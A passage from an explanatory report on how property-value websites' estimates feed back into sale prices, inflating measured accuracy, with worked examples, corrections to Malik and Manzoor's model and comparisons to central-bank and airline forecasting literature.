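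These diagnostics also start from lost accuracy, and feedback can hide some of that loss. In period 1 of the worked example, the estimate is 100 and the homes sell for 105. The mix of homes hasn't changed, so DISDE would attribute the whole squared error of 25 to a change in Y given X. Had nobody relied on the estimate, the homes would have sold for 110 and the squared error would have been 100. DISDE cannot detect that the smaller error came from a larger intrinsic shift partly offset by an induced one.

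Performative prediction has a split that does include the model as a cause. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide a new model's error after deployment into its error on today's data and the change in error caused by deploying it. They call reducing the first term "learning" and reducing the second "steering". In period 1, an estimate of 110 would be off by 5 on today's prices. If the operators published it, prices would move to 110 and the error would disappear. But the formula holds everything except the deployed model fixed. In practice, the operators see the effect of deployment only later, when tastes may also have changed.

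### Why before-and-after records cannot identify the cause

Suppose an analyst has records for a large group of identical homes before and after a website revised its algorithm. The first two columns below list what she can observe, and the last two list the true values implied by different assumptions about reliance.

| | Estimate | Average price | True value if α = 0 | True value if α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
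| **Before** | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| **After** | 120 | 110 | 110 | 100 |

Preference change alone and feedback alone fit the records equally well. If nobody relies on the website, the true value of these homes has risen by 10 because people want them more, and the website's estimate rose too far. If reliance is 0.5, people's tastes haven't changed, and buyers paid 10 more because the estimate rose by 20.

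So does everything in between. Solving the pricing equation for v gives:

v = (price − α × z) / (1 − α)

At a reliance of 0.15, the true value after the revision would be about 108.2, so about 8.2 of the rise would be intrinsic and 1.8 induced. Ten thousand more sales would make the estimate of the average price more precise but would not help decide between these explanations. DISDE would not help either, because a model that predicted 100 for these homes is now wrong by 10 whichever explanation is true.

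Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, make the general point that changes with different causes can look the same in the joint distribution of features and outcomes. They classify changes by the part of the causal system that altered. A change in tastes would be "target drift" in their scheme, because it alters how prices arise from their causes. A revised algorithm would be "endogenous drift", by which they mean a change in how some variable inside the system responds to its causes. (The term does not mean that a predictive model caused the drift, as it does in Lee and Zrnic's work.)

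Under their scheme, homes with the same features and the same estimate should sell for the same price as before if only the algorithm changed, but for a different price if tastes changed. The records above don't allow this test, because every home had an estimate of 100 before the revision and 120 after it.

Even within a single period, recording the estimates isn't enough. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proved that if a model always gives the same prediction for the same features, data collected while it is in use cannot in general identify the effect of its predictions. For example, if a website estimates every flat at $4,000 per square metre and flats sell for exactly that, buyers might value space at $4,000 per square metre and ignore the website, or they might value it at $2,000 and add half of the published estimate.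 Both descriptions fit every sale because the estimate is always proportional to the floor area.

A revision to the algorithm partly breaks this link, since it gives the same flat a new estimate. But the old and new estimates come from different dates, so an analyst who compares the prices has to assume that tastes stayed the same between those dates, or that they changed in the same way for flats whose estimates did not move.

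Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that assumptions about the shape of people's preferences can also identify the effect. If buyers' own valuations rise in a straight line with floor area while the website's estimates follow a curve, any matching curve in the sale prices must come from the website, and its size measures how much people rely on the estimates. But if buyers value the tenth extra square metre less than the first, someone using the same calculation would mistake their tastes for the website's influence.

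Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* that standard drift-detection software raises an alarm when the data change but cannot distinguish a shift that the model induced from one that would have happened anyway. Their own detector can, but only because it deliberately varies the predictions that people receive.

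## Why measured accuracy rises as prices drift from true value

A website that publishes home values can check them only against sale prices, which buyers and sellers agree on after looking at the published values. The measured error is the gap between the estimate and the sale price. It shrinks when people rely on the website, even if the true error, which is the estimate's unobserved distance from the true value, stays the same or grows.

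Suppose a home has a true value of $500,000 and a website estimates it at $520,000. If nobody looks at the website, the home sells for about $500,000 and the operators record an error of $20,000. If buyers and sellers give the estimate half the weight, the home sells for about $510,000 and the operators record an error of $10,000, even though the estimate is still $20,000 above the true value.

### What the operators can record

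A sale price is (1 − α) × v + α × z, plus price noise. Subtracting it from the estimate gives:

z − price = (1 − α) × (z − v) − price noise

The variance of the noise is (1 − α)² × δσ_e², because people who lean on the same figure disagree less. If the noise is unrelated to the estimate's error, then:

measured error variance = (1 − α)² × (true error variance + δσ_e²)

(In their main text, Malik and Manzoor print σ_z² in place of σ_e² in the last term, but their appendix has the correct version.)

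When nobody relies on the website, the measured error is slightly larger than the true error because it includes the noise in sale prices. Very little reliance is enough to reverse this. If the true error variance is 3.5 times σ_e², as in an example from Malik and Manzoor, the measured error falls below the true error once reliance passes about 2%.

The earlier example of a cluster with 25 sales had a typical chance error of $2,000 in the average price, which implies noise of about $10,000 in a single price. As reliance rises, the true and measured errors in that example move in opposite directions:

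| Reliance | Typical true error | Typical measured error |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | $22,400 | $24,600 |
| **0.15** | $22,500 | $20,900 |
| **0.5** | $23,100 | $12,600 |
| **0.9** | $30,400 | $3,200 |

The usual safeguard in machine learning is to test a model on data it did not see in training. Malik and Manzoor note that platforms such as Zillow base their accuracy figures on such tests, which would be the right method without feedback. The method fails with feedback because the buyers and sellers in the test sales had also seen the estimates.

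High measured accuracy can also mislead operators who want to expand. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, study how well a model's performance on a sample predicts its performance on a whole population when either group may react to the predictions. One of their examples is a company that tests a routing app on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the sample's behavior confirms the predictions and the wider population's behavior then refutes them.

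In housing, the problem can arise without the wider population refuting anything. A website with a typical measured error of $10,000 in a city where reliance is 0.5 would have a typical error of $20,000 in an identical city where nobody had heard of it.

Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how misleading the sample can be. The limits depend partly on the share of people in the sample who changed their behaviour because of the predictions. A routing company can measure this share by counting the drivers who switched routes, but a property website doesn't know which buyers would otherwise have offered less. They also find a trade-off between changing a population and learning about it. They illustrate it with German records of job seekers, where their guarantee weakens as job centres use predictions to assign more people to training.

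### Errors that accumulate

The equation for measured error describes a single round. To see what happens over many rounds, consider a large cluster of identical homes whose true value changes by the same amount, e, each year.

Let d be the amount by which the estimate falls short of the true value. The average sale price is then v − αd, and this becomes the next estimate. Meanwhile, the true value moves to v + e. The new shortfall is therefore:

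d(t+1) = e + α × d(t)

Each year adds a new error and keeps a fraction α of the old one. Because e is independent of earlier changes, the variances add. Once the variance of d stops changing, it must equal σ_rw² plus α² times itself, which gives:

true error variance = σ_rw² / (1 − α²)

Multiplying by (1 − α)² gives the measured version, leaving out sampling noise:

measured error variance = σ_rw² × (1 − α) / (1 + α)

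The table below was calculated for this report from the model's equations and doesn't appear in Malik and Manzoor's paper. Variances are in units of σ_rw². The last column shows price bias, the part of the estimate's error that passes into sale prices. Its variance is α² times the true error variance.

| Reliance | True error | Measured error | Price bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
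| **0.15** | 1.02 | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| **0.5** | 1.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| **0.9** | 5.26 | 0.05 | 4.26 |
| **1** | Grows without limit | 0 | Grows without limit |

If tastes typically change by $10,000 a year and reliance is 0.9, the estimates are typically wrong by about $22,900 and sale prices by about $20,600. The operators record a typical error of $2,300, so the website appears ten times as accurate as it is.

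At full reliance, every home sells for exactly its estimate, so the operators record no error. Prices stop moving, but tastes continue to change, and the typical gap between price and true value grows from $10,000 after one year to $50,000 after 25.

Malik and Manzoor describe prices at full reliance as "entirely random" relative to what people want, but their formula for true error doesn't support this. The formula treats errors as independent from home to home, which makes prices at full reliance only about as inaccurate as the algorithm was before the website published anything. Prices can drift without limit only if many homes share an error. Even then, prices stay still while true values move away from them, so they are not erratic in the ordinary sense.

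Contaminated prices also make it harder to recognise a better model. In the earlier example, the home has a true value of $500,000 and an estimate of $520,000, so it sells for $514,000 if reliance is 0.7. A test against this sale price would show an error of $6,000 for the published estimate and $14,000 for a new model that correctly estimated $500,000. The correct estimate appears less accurate than the published one whenever reliance is above one half.

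Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that operators can easily check whether a model is performatively stable by fitting a new model to current data and seeing whether it does better. Operators can't use this check to find out whether a different model would do better once deployed, because current data don't show how people would respond to it. At full reliance, any published estimate passes the stability test.

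Feedback can also lower a model's measured accuracy. In financial markets, traders who act on a forecast can move the price against it. *Algometrics* (Schmitt, 2026) compares two forecasters in a simple model of this effect. One makes full use of a signal, and the other makes forecasts a quarter as large. The full forecast is more accurate on historical data, but the smaller one has less error after deployment if trading on a forecast shifts the outcome in the opposite direction by more than 60% of the forecast's size.

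Schmitt also proves that data from before anyone acted on the forecasts cannot show how accurate they will be afterwards, though a trading firm in the model would at least see its errors grow. The operators of a property website have the reverse problem. They know how well their estimates match prices after publication, but not how well they would match prices that nobody had influenced.

### When reliance follows reported accuracy

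People are likely to rely more on a website that appears more accurate. Malik and Manzoor assume that they follow this rule:

α = σ_e² / (σ_e² + measured error variance)

The same formula minimises the average squared error when someone combines two independent, unbiased estimates, provided it uses the true error variance. People in the model use the measured error variance because that is the figure the website gives them.

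The rule creates a second loop. Higher reliance lowers the measured error, and a lower measured error raises reliance. Let R be the measured error variance before publication, divided by σ_e². If the true error stays constant, each round of reported accuracy changes reliance to:

next α = 1 / (1 + (1 − α)² × R)

When R = 2, reliance climbs from 0 to 0.33, 0.53, 0.69 and 0.84, and then to 1. When R = 6, it rises to 0.14, then 0.18, and settles at 0.21.

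Reliance stops changing when α = 1 or when α × (1 − α) = 1/R. Since α × (1 − α) is never more than one quarter, reliance can settle only at α = 1 when R is below 4. When R is above 4 there are two other solutions, and the lower one is stable. With R = 6, the two solutions are 0.21 and 0.79, so reliance would fall back to 0.21 if pushed to 0.75 but climb to 1 if pushed to 0.80.

R compares variances, so R = 4 means the website's typical error is twice as large as people's own. A website can therefore completely displace people's judgement even if its estimates are worse than their guesses. At R = 2, its typical error before publication is about 41% larger than theirs.

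Malik and Manzoor illustrate the loop with million-dollar homes, a measured error of $20,000 before publication and a private valuation error of $10,000. Reliance rises from 0 to 0.2, then to 0.28, and they say it reaches equilibrium at 0.5. These figures make R exactly 4, which puts the example on the boundary between the two outcomes. Reliance approaches 0.5 slowly, reaching only 0.43 after ten rounds, and if chance pushed it above 0.5, it would continue rising to 1.

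The example is also slightly inconsistent. Its true error variance of 3.5 times σ_e² implies an R of about 3.67 when δ is 1/6. With that value, reliance passes 0.5 in the eighth round and 0.99 in the twentieth. Under the paper's condition, full reliance is then the only equilibrium. The model doesn't specify how long a round takes, so rounds can't be converted to years.

Improving the algorithm can make prices worse. More data or a more powerful model lowers R, and Malik and Manzoor point out that this can tip a market into full reliance. If an improvement reduces R from 6 to 3, reliance rises from 0.21 to 1 and the average squared error of sale prices grows nearly eightfold, even though the algorithm itself has become more accurate. Full reliance is also more likely when people are bad at valuing homes, because a larger σ_e² lowers R.

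A separate mathematical model leads to the same conclusion about measured error. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning Systems* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) uses house-price prediction to illustrate a system that learns partly from its own output. The paper follows the distribution of a model's errors, measured against recorded outcomes, from round to round. In its main theorem, a factor ψ describes how tightly the errors concentrate around zero. The distribution collapses into a spike at zero if ψ grows without limit, and spreads out without limit if ψ shrinks to zero.

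In the housing model with a constant true error, this factor is 1/(1 − α). It stays finite if reliance settles at 0.21 and grows without limit if reliance rises to 1. Veprikov and colleagues interpret the collapse of the error rate towards zero as evidence of a positive feedback loop, so such a fall could be a warning sign. Their theorem covers only recorded outcomes and places no limit on the true error.

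### Does feedback always increase the true error?

As noted earlier, the proof of Malik and Manzoor's first proposition, that feedback always increases the true error, contains a sign error. Let m be the number of sales in a cluster, and let A be the combined variance from preference movement and unpriced features. Their equation for the true error, before they simplify it, is:

true error variance = (A + (1 − α)² × δσ_e² / m) / (1 − α² / m)

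The paper sets the denominator to 1 because m is large. The remaining expression falls by α(2 − α) × δσ_e² / m as reliance rises, but the next equation adds this amount when it should subtract it.

The denominator works in the other direction, because it represents the earlier errors that return through sale prices. If we restore it, feedback increases the true error only when:

true error variance without feedback > δσ_e² × (2 − α) / α

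The size of the cluster cancels out, and the condition can be written as α > 2δ/R. With δ at 1/6, feedback increases the true error when reliance exceeds about 0.17 if R = 2, or about 0.06 if R = 6. The proposition is therefore false at low reliance.

It holds at almost every equilibrium of the reliance rule, because people who follow the rule end up relying on the website more than this. The exception is a website whose estimates, before publication, were already more accurate than the market's sale prices.

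If errors are independent, as Malik and Manzoor assume, the effect is small in either direction. With 25 sales in each cluster, the returning errors add at most about 4% to the true error variance. The large increases in the table of accumulated errors come from changes in taste that affect many homes at once.

Measured error still falls to zero at full reliance after the correction. The factor (1 − α)² multiplies the whole expression, so changing the true error by a few per cent makes little difference. Measured error falls to zero even when errors are shared and the true error grows without limit, because (1 − α) / (1 + α) also falls to zero.

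However, shared errors make full reliance harder to reach. Suppose changes in taste across a whole cluster cause all of the error, and reliance adjusts so slowly that the true error has time to settle at each level. Let S be σ_rw² divided by σ_e², and ignore price noise. If S is below 2, the only equilibrium is full reliance, α = 1. If S is above 2, there is a second equilibrium at α = 1/(S − 1). When S is 3, for example, reliance settles at 0.5. Full reliance is no longer stable because the growing true error keeps part of the measured error visible.

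The threshold falls from 4 to about 2 if people change their habits slowly. If they respond quickly to better accuracy figures, the true error has little time to accumulate, and the original threshold of 4 is more accurate.

### People who know about the loop, and people who ignore the website

One objection is that buyers and sellers might realise that the accuracy figures are inflated. Malik and Manzoor consider people who know the true error and use it in the reliance rule. When R = 2, they would give the estimate a weight of about 0.35, compared with 1 for people who trust the published figure. The measured error variance would still be less than half the true variance, but it would no longer mislead anyone.

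This is a demanding assumption, since nobody observes the true error and most people rarely buy or sell a home. Even if it holds, the effect on prices remains, because the weight that suits an individual is higher than the one that would make sale prices most accurate, as in the painting example. Here, the most accurate weight is only about 0.08. Individual sellers have no incentive to correct this either. Each would like the website to hide its estimates for everyone else's homes, to keep the training data uncontaminated, but gains nothing by hiding the estimate for her own.

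Many people may also ignore or distrust the website. Malik and Manzoor represent this by multiplying the reliance rule by an adoption level, λ, between 0 and 1. With R = 2, if λ is 0.4, reliance settles at about 0.17 and the typical measured error falls by 17%. If λ is 0.9, reliance settles at about 0.87 and the typical measured error falls by 87%. Low adoption therefore gives good protection, but there is much less protection when nearly everyone uses the website.

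Malik and Manzoor also simulated markets with adoption rates of 40% and 90%. The website's overconfidence rose and fell in cycles, and was milder at 40%. They suggest that it falls when homes become so badly mispriced that they are hard to buy or sell at the published figure, and people stop trusting that figure.

Low adoption may explain why reliance in their Zillow data averaged only 15%. With full adoption, the rule would produce that figure only if R were about 7.8, meaning that the website's typical error before publication was 2.8 times people's own. The older surveys put people's errors between 5.3% and 16%, so the website's error would have been roughly 15% to 45%. Malik and Manzoor note that platforms report low error rates, so it seems more likely that many people ignored the estimates or gave them less weight than the rule implies. If so, reliance could rise because habits change,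 even if the algorithm doesn't improve.

### Why accurate predictions can be undesirable

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount how Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern's worry about economic forecasts in 1954. They showed that if the outcome responds to predictions without sudden jumps, some prediction will come true after it is published. In the housing model, the pricing equation describes this response. Below full reliance, only an estimate equal to the true value comes true on average. At full reliance, every estimate comes true, so a perfect record no longer provides evidence about what people want.

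The 1954 proofs showed that such predictions exist but not how to find them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can always find them efficiently, even if people's responses jump. Such jumps are common in practice. For example, a school might give extra help only to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a fixed cut-off.

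Perdomo's standard of accuracy is multicalibration. For home values, it would mean that homes with an estimate of $500,000 sell for $500,000 on average, both overall and within each of many chosen groups, such as the homes in one suburb. The method has three steps:

1. Take an existing forecasting algorithm whose errors average out over time even against an adversary who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.
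2. Run it for n rounds on real people. They may respond to the forecasts in any way, but they can't do worse than the adversary.
3. Keep the prediction rule from every round, and for each new case choose one of these rules at random.

The remaining miscalibration shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does in prediction problems without feedback. The theorem assumes that outcomes stay within fixed limits and that predictions affect outcomes but not features. It also assumes that people always respond to a given prediction the same way, so it doesn't cover a market where tastes are changing.

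Perdomo shows that predictions can meet this standard and still be almost worthless. For yes-or-no outcomes, a multicalibrated predictor is also performatively stable, but a different predictor might have produced data that were much easier to predict.

The proof uses an outcome whose probability closely follows the published forecast. In a housing version, a website publishes the chance, p, that a home will sell within a month. The actual chance is p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if p is higher. No single forecast is exactly right. For example, publishing 0.5 makes the chance 0.51, and publishing 0.501 makes it 0.491. If the website switches at random between publishing 0.5 and 0.501, its forecasts match the outcomes almost exactly on average.

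Yet those forecasts are no more informative than a coin toss. Their average squared error is about 0.25, the largest that any forecast could have in this market. The problem would not show up in the sales records, because about half of the homes do sell. If the website published 0 for every home, only 1% would sell and the average squared error would be 0.01. If it published 1, 99% would sell and the error would be the same. The two forecasts are equally accurate, but sellers would have a strong preference between them.

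## When a wrong price destroys surplus and when it only moves money

Sale prices can drift far from true value without making people poorer overall, because the seller gains whatever the buyer overpays. Social surplus falls only when someone loses something that nobody else gains, so large pricing errors alone do not establish the loss that Malik and Manzoor describe.

*How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) makes the same distinction for shoppers who misjudge their own tastes. If such a shopper pays the wrong price, money moves between her and the seller without changing total surplus. Total surplus can only fall if she ends up with the wrong mix of goods, and both she and the seller can be worse off.

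In a housing market, a wrong estimate can cause a real loss in four ways:

- A worthwhile sale fails.
- A sale goes through that leaves the home with someone who values it less.
- People who dislike risk face less predictable prices.
- Owners and builders spend money on the strength of wrong prices.

### Sales that fail and sales that shouldn't happen

The earlier buyer and seller value a home at 108 and 100 (in thousands of dollars), so trading would create a surplus of 8. A website then publishes an estimate of 120. The seller averages it with her own value of 100 and now refuses anything below 110, while the buyer ignores the website and still won't go above 108. They can't agree, and the 8 is lost because the seller is holding out for a higher price, even though she enjoys the home no more than before.

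If the buyer also gives the estimate half the weight, he will pay up to 114, and the sale still goes through. At a price of 112, the seller gains 12 and the buyer loses 4, because the home is worth only 108 to him, so the total surplus is still 8.

When both sides have the same reliance, α, the gap between their valuations becomes:

new gap = (1 − α) × old gap

The gap shrinks but doesn't change sign unless reliance is full, so an estimate that both sides trust equally does not turn a good sale into a bad one. It can still block a good sale if selling is expensive. Suppose agents' fees and taxes come to 5. The sale is worth making because the original gap of 8 is more than 5, but at a reliance of one half the gap is only 4 and the sale fails. This assumes that the website's estimate changes what a home is worth to people personally, but a buyer who wants a garden for her children probably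 won't want it less because of an estimate.

An estimate that influences only the buyer can cause a wasteful sale. If he values the home at 95 and the seller values it at 100, they shouldn't trade. But if he sees an estimate of 120 and gives it half the weight, the most he will pay rises to 107.5, and they might agree on a price of 104. He then loses 9 and she gains 4, so total surplus falls by 5.

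It is therefore more dangerous for buyers and sellers to rely on estimates unequally than for both to rely on them heavily. Malik and Manzoor's average figure of 15% comes from sale prices, so we can't tell from it whether buyers and sellers differ in their reliance. The accuracy figures also omit failed sales, because a home that doesn't sell has no price to compare with its estimate.

Wrong prices can also misdirect investment. Suppose a flat would cost 100 to build and has a true value of 95. If the website estimates such flats at 115 and reliance is one half, they sell for 105. The builder makes 5 on each flat and the buyer overpays by 10, a net loss of 5 per flat. Wrong prices can also discourage worthwhile investment. In the earlier kitchen example, a new kitchen worth $20,000 to buyers raised the sale price by only $10,000 because the website's estimate didn't include it. If the kitchen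 costs $15,000 to install, an owner who plans to sell will leave the old one in, even though a new one would be worth $5,000 more to buyers than it costs.

Malik and Manzoor base their argument for harm on risk. They do not model construction. They mention that an owner who underestimates what her home would sell for may stay out of the market, but their payoff formulas cover only owners who sell, so the formulas omit this loss.

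### What publication saves sellers, and the risk it adds

People who have seen the same published estimate disagree less, so they spend less time searching for a price.

The earlier search example shows how much there is to save. The best offer averages $500,000, each period of waiting costs $7,500, and sellers guess too low, correctly or too high. The seller who guesses too low sells for $485,000 after one period. The other two spend one period learning what buyers will pay, then need two more on average to sell at $500,000, because only half of the best offers reach that price. All three expect to net $477,500 after waiting costs. The average sale price is $495,000, so waiting costs average $17,500.

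Malik and Manzoor express the average payoff as:

average payoff = μ − Γ × (1 − α) × σ_e

Here μ is the average best offer and (1 − α) × σ_e is the typical disagreement that remains after people see the estimate. Γ converts disagreement into lost payoff. It depends on κ, the cost of waiting one period divided by the typical disagreement. In the example, σ_e is about $24,500, κ is 0.31 and Γ is 0.92, so the formula again gives $477,500.

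At full reliance nobody disagrees, and the formula gives an average payoff of $500,000. The gain is $22,500, which is more than sellers were spending on waiting. The extra $5,000 arises because the formula uses the average best offer, $500,000, whereas homes sell for $495,000 on average. If the estimates are right on average, they also average $495,000, and the extra $5,000 could only come from buyers, so it would not count as surplus. The formula also lets the cost of waiting fall to zero as disagreement disappears, but sellers' mortgage payments don't depend on whether people agree about prices. If one period on the market still costs $7,500, the gain without the extra $5,000 is $10,000.

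A risk-neutral seller, who cares only about her average payoff, therefore gains from publication, though less than the formula implies. Malik and Manzoor state in their seventh proposition that such sellers always gain as reliance rises. This holds if the cost of waiting, κ, is above about 0.04, or roughly $1,000 a period in the example. Below that, a patient seller can profit from disagreement by holding out for an unusually high offer, and publication takes that chance away. Their analysis leaves out waiting costs this low.

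Publication also adds price bias. This bias averages out across many homes, but a family usually sells only one. If the price is equally likely to be $40,000 too high or $40,000 too low, buyer and seller both face a gamble. The money only moves from one to the other, but the risk is a real cost because both might have paid beforehand to avoid it.

The variance of a seller's payoff is:

payoff variance = Ω × (1 − α)² × σ_e² + α² × true error variance

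Ω is the payoff variance without a published estimate, divided by σ_e². It is about one eighth in the search example, where only the length of the wait is uncertain. The formula has the same structure as those for errors in valuations and sale prices, and the sixth proposition gives the reliance at which each of these three quantities starts to rise. If the true error variance is three times σ_e², valuations become less accurate once reliance passes 0.25, sale prices become less accurate once it passes 0.05, and payoffs become less predictable once it passes 0.04.

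The rest of the seventh proposition weighs the two effects for sellers who dislike risk. They are worse off at full reliance than with no published estimate if:

true error variance / σ_e² > (√Ω + 2Γ / a)² − δ / m

The new symbol, a, measures how much a seller dislikes risk. As before, δ is the share of the variance in valuations that remains in sale prices, and m is the number of sales in a cluster. The last term can be ignored because it is less than 0.01 with 25 sales and carries over the sign error from the first proposition. The other terms compare what publication saves sellers with the risk it adds. When Γ is high, publication saves sellers a lot of costly searching, so the website has to be less accurate before they lose overall. If a is high, they mind the added risk more, and a smaller inaccuracy is enough to make them lose.

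In the search example, the threshold is about 4.8 if a is 1 and 1.6 if a is 2. Full reliance is the only equilibrium when the ratio on the left is below about 3.8. For the market to be bound for full reliance and for sellers to lose when it gets there, a has to be above about 1.15. On the paper's scale, a seller with that value of a would pay $5,700 to avoid a coin toss for $10,000 either way. Few people are that cautious. If a period's wait costs $2,450 instead of $7,500, the paper's formulas lower the requirement to about $1,600, because there is less searching to save. (A later passage in the paper states that costlier waiting makes harm more likely, which contradicts the formula.)

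Malik and Manzoor use an unusual scale for risk. They subtract a/2 times the standard deviation of payoffs, but the utility function they start from implies subtracting a/2 times the variance when payoffs follow a bell curve. With the variance, the deduction is almost zero for small risks and very large for large ones.

Suppose a website's typical true error is $42,400, so the error's variance is three times σ_e². Under the usual formula, a seller who would pay $200 to avoid the $10,000 coin toss would pay about $3,600 to avoid this pricing risk. Publication saves her at least $10,000, so she still gains. She would lose only if she were willing to pay at least $600 to avoid the coin toss, or $1,300 if the paper's figure for the saving is right. A household with nearly all its wealth in its home might be that cautious, but a company that trades hundreds of homes would not be, because its gains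 and losses average out. Malik and Manzoor expect such investors to benefit most.

The proposition is also limited to sellers. Buyers face the same pricing risk in reverse and have their own search costs to save. Malik and Manzoor cite a survey in which the average American buyer toured 15 homes and made offers on 10. A full account of social surplus would add up both sides and include the sales that fail, so their claim about surplus goes beyond what they prove. The condition depends on accuracy, waiting costs and attitudes to risk, but not on the share of the shift that comes from feedback, although the claim in their literature review depends on that share.

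### How a better model can do harm

We can now weigh the danger that a better algorithm will tip a market into full reliance against what sellers save. Suppose people's own valuations are typically off by $10,000. The table compares a market with no published estimates, one with a website whose true error variance is 6σ_e², and one with a better website whose true error variance is 3σ_e².

| | Typical true error of the estimate | Reliance | Typical disagreement | Typical error in sale prices |
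|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No website** | | 0 | $10,000 | $4,100 |
| **First website** | $24,500 | 0.20 | $8,000 | $6,000 |
| **Better website** | $17,300 | 1 | $0 | $17,300 |

The error variance of sale prices is 0.17σ_e² with no website, 0.35σ_e² with the first website and 3σ_e² with the better one. The better website's algorithm makes smaller errors, but a much larger share of each error ends up in the price.

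Whether this hurts sellers depends on how they weigh disagreement against risk. Under the paper's formulas, with Γ at 0.92 and Ω at one eighth, a seller with a = 1 loses the equivalent of $11,000 to searching and risk with no website, $10,200 with the first website and $8,700 with the better one. She prefers the better algorithm even though it makes prices much less accurate. For a seller with a = 2, the figures are $12,700, $13,000 and $17,300, so she would rather have no website.

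The example therefore establishes a loss only for people who strongly dislike risk, unless the errors also stop good sales or misdirect building.

### Public information that people weigh too heavily

Well before property websites existed, economists were asking whether public information could do harm. In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) describe a large group of people who each choose a number. Each person wants that number to be close to some unknown truth, such as the state of the economy, but also close to what others choose, as investors do when they try to guess what other investors will pay. Everyone sees the same public signal, and each person also has a private one.

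Let P be the precision of the public signal and q that of each private signal, where precision is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Let r, between 0 and 1, be the weight people put on matching the crowd. Each person then chooses:

[P × public signal + (1 − r) × q × private signal] / [P + (1 − r) × q]

If r is zero, people weigh the two signals by their accuracy. As r rises, each person rationally gives the public signal more weight, because it is the better guide to what others will do. Competing to match the crowd is zero-sum, because those who guess it well gain at the expense of those who don't. These gains and losses cancel out of total welfare, as an overpayment for a house does, so total welfare depends only on the average squared distance between people's choices and the truth.

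Making the public signal slightly more precise reduces welfare when:

P / q < (2r − 1) × (1 − r)

Suppose r is 0.75 and the error variance of the public signal is eight times that of a private one. Based on accuracy alone, the public signal should get a weight of one ninth, but people give it one third. Their average squared error is then a third larger than it would be without the public signal.

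The result became an argument for central banks to reveal less. Svensson (2006), in a comment also called *Social Value of Public Information*, points out that the condition almost never holds. The right-hand side is at most one eighth, when r is 0.75, so extra precision does harm only if the variance of the public error is more than eight times that of an individual's error. For any other value of r, the ratio must be even larger. Svensson considers this very unlikely because central banks spend far more on data than any one firm does.

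He also compares publishing a signal with publishing nothing. Publishing is worse when P/q is below 2r − 1. If r is 0.75, for example, publishing is worse only if the public signal's variance is more than twice the private signal's. A public signal as accurate as a private one is therefore always better than publishing nothing.

Property websites could more easily fall into the harmful range. In the table above, the first website's estimates had six times the error variance of people's own valuations, and the better website's had three times. If r were 0.75, the formulas would make both websites worse than none, with the first raising average squared error by 32% and the better one by 16%. In Malik and Manzoor's model, the better website does more harm because people misjudge its accuracy, whereas in Morris and Shin's model everyone knows exactly how precise the signals are.

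A variation that Morris and Shin consider is closer to a housing market. Suppose that only the average choice of n people matters. As n grows, their private errors tend to cancel but the public error stays the same size, so the best weight on the public signal, P / (P + n × q), shrinks. With n = 6, this equals the weight that minimises price errors in Malik and Manzoor's model when δ is 1/6. Bargaining in their model then removes as much disagreement as averaging six people's opinions would.

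Morris, Shin and Tong's reply to Svensson, also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepts his conclusions for the original model but argues that the model's signals are unrealistically independent. A central bank that shapes what the market believes and then consults the market for guidance will "see merely its own reflection". In their example, the bank can combine two sources, one of which shares an error with people's private information. If the bank publishes its best estimate from both sources, average squared error is 0.39. If it ignores the source with the shared error, the signal it publishes has twice the error variance, but average squared error falls to 0.35.

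Svensson replies in a footnote that if the bank gathered and averaged private signals, the shared error would be smaller and publishing the best estimate would then help. Averaging protects a home-value website less, because the prices it averages can all contain the website's own earlier errors.

The debate also depends on whether a central bank can do more than make announcements. James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, let the bank also act on the economy directly and find that this considerably strengthens Morris and Shin's original conclusion. A property website that only publishes estimates has no comparable way to intervene.

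### Forecasts that weaken their own evidence

In Morris and Shin's original model, what the authorities publish does not affect the quality of private signals. In a market, people learn much of what they know from prices, and prices contain information only because people act on their private knowledge.

Amador and Weill (2010), in *Learning from Prices*, study an economy in which people learn from prices about changes in productivity and in the money supply. An official announcement gives people new information but also makes prices less informative, and the second effect can be larger. The announcement can therefore leave people more uncertain about the money supply than they would have been without it, and welfare can fall. In an earlier version of the paper, Amador and Weill report that their results hold under several changes to the model, including adding a bond market.

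Housing has the same weakness, because prices follow changes in taste with a delay. At a reliance of 0.8, homeowners, builders and banks that use sales to judge what people want will see only a fifth of a change in taste in the first year. People who never visit the website also lose, because they too use sale prices to decide what to build, how much to lend or what price to ask.

Airlines met a related problem in their booking systems. An airline usually holds back some seats for travellers who book late and pay a high fare, and it uses past sales at that fare to decide how many. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) shows what happens if the airline doesn't account for some of those travellers buying cheap seats instead.

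Suppose an airline reserves 40 seats for high-fare travellers, but 8 of the 40 people who would have paid the high fare buy cheap seats instead. The airline records 32 high-fare sales, takes that as the demand, and reserves only 32 seats on the next flight. That puts 8 more cheap seats on sale, which draw away more high-fare travellers. High-fare sales, reserved seats and revenue keep falling, and each new forecast seems to justify the previous cut. Cooper and colleagues trace the effect to an incorrect assumption about how customers behave, so collecting more sales records of the same kind would not fix it.

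A fall in the airline's revenue may only move surplus to travellers. A traveller who would have paid $600 and flies for $200 gains the $400 that the airline loses. Society loses only if the change alters who flies or how many flights run, for instance if early bookers take every seat and someone with an urgent reason to travel can't get on. The airline can notice the problem more easily than the operators of a property website can, because its revenue falls, while the website's measured error shrinks as the problem gets worse.

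### When competitors respond to accuracy

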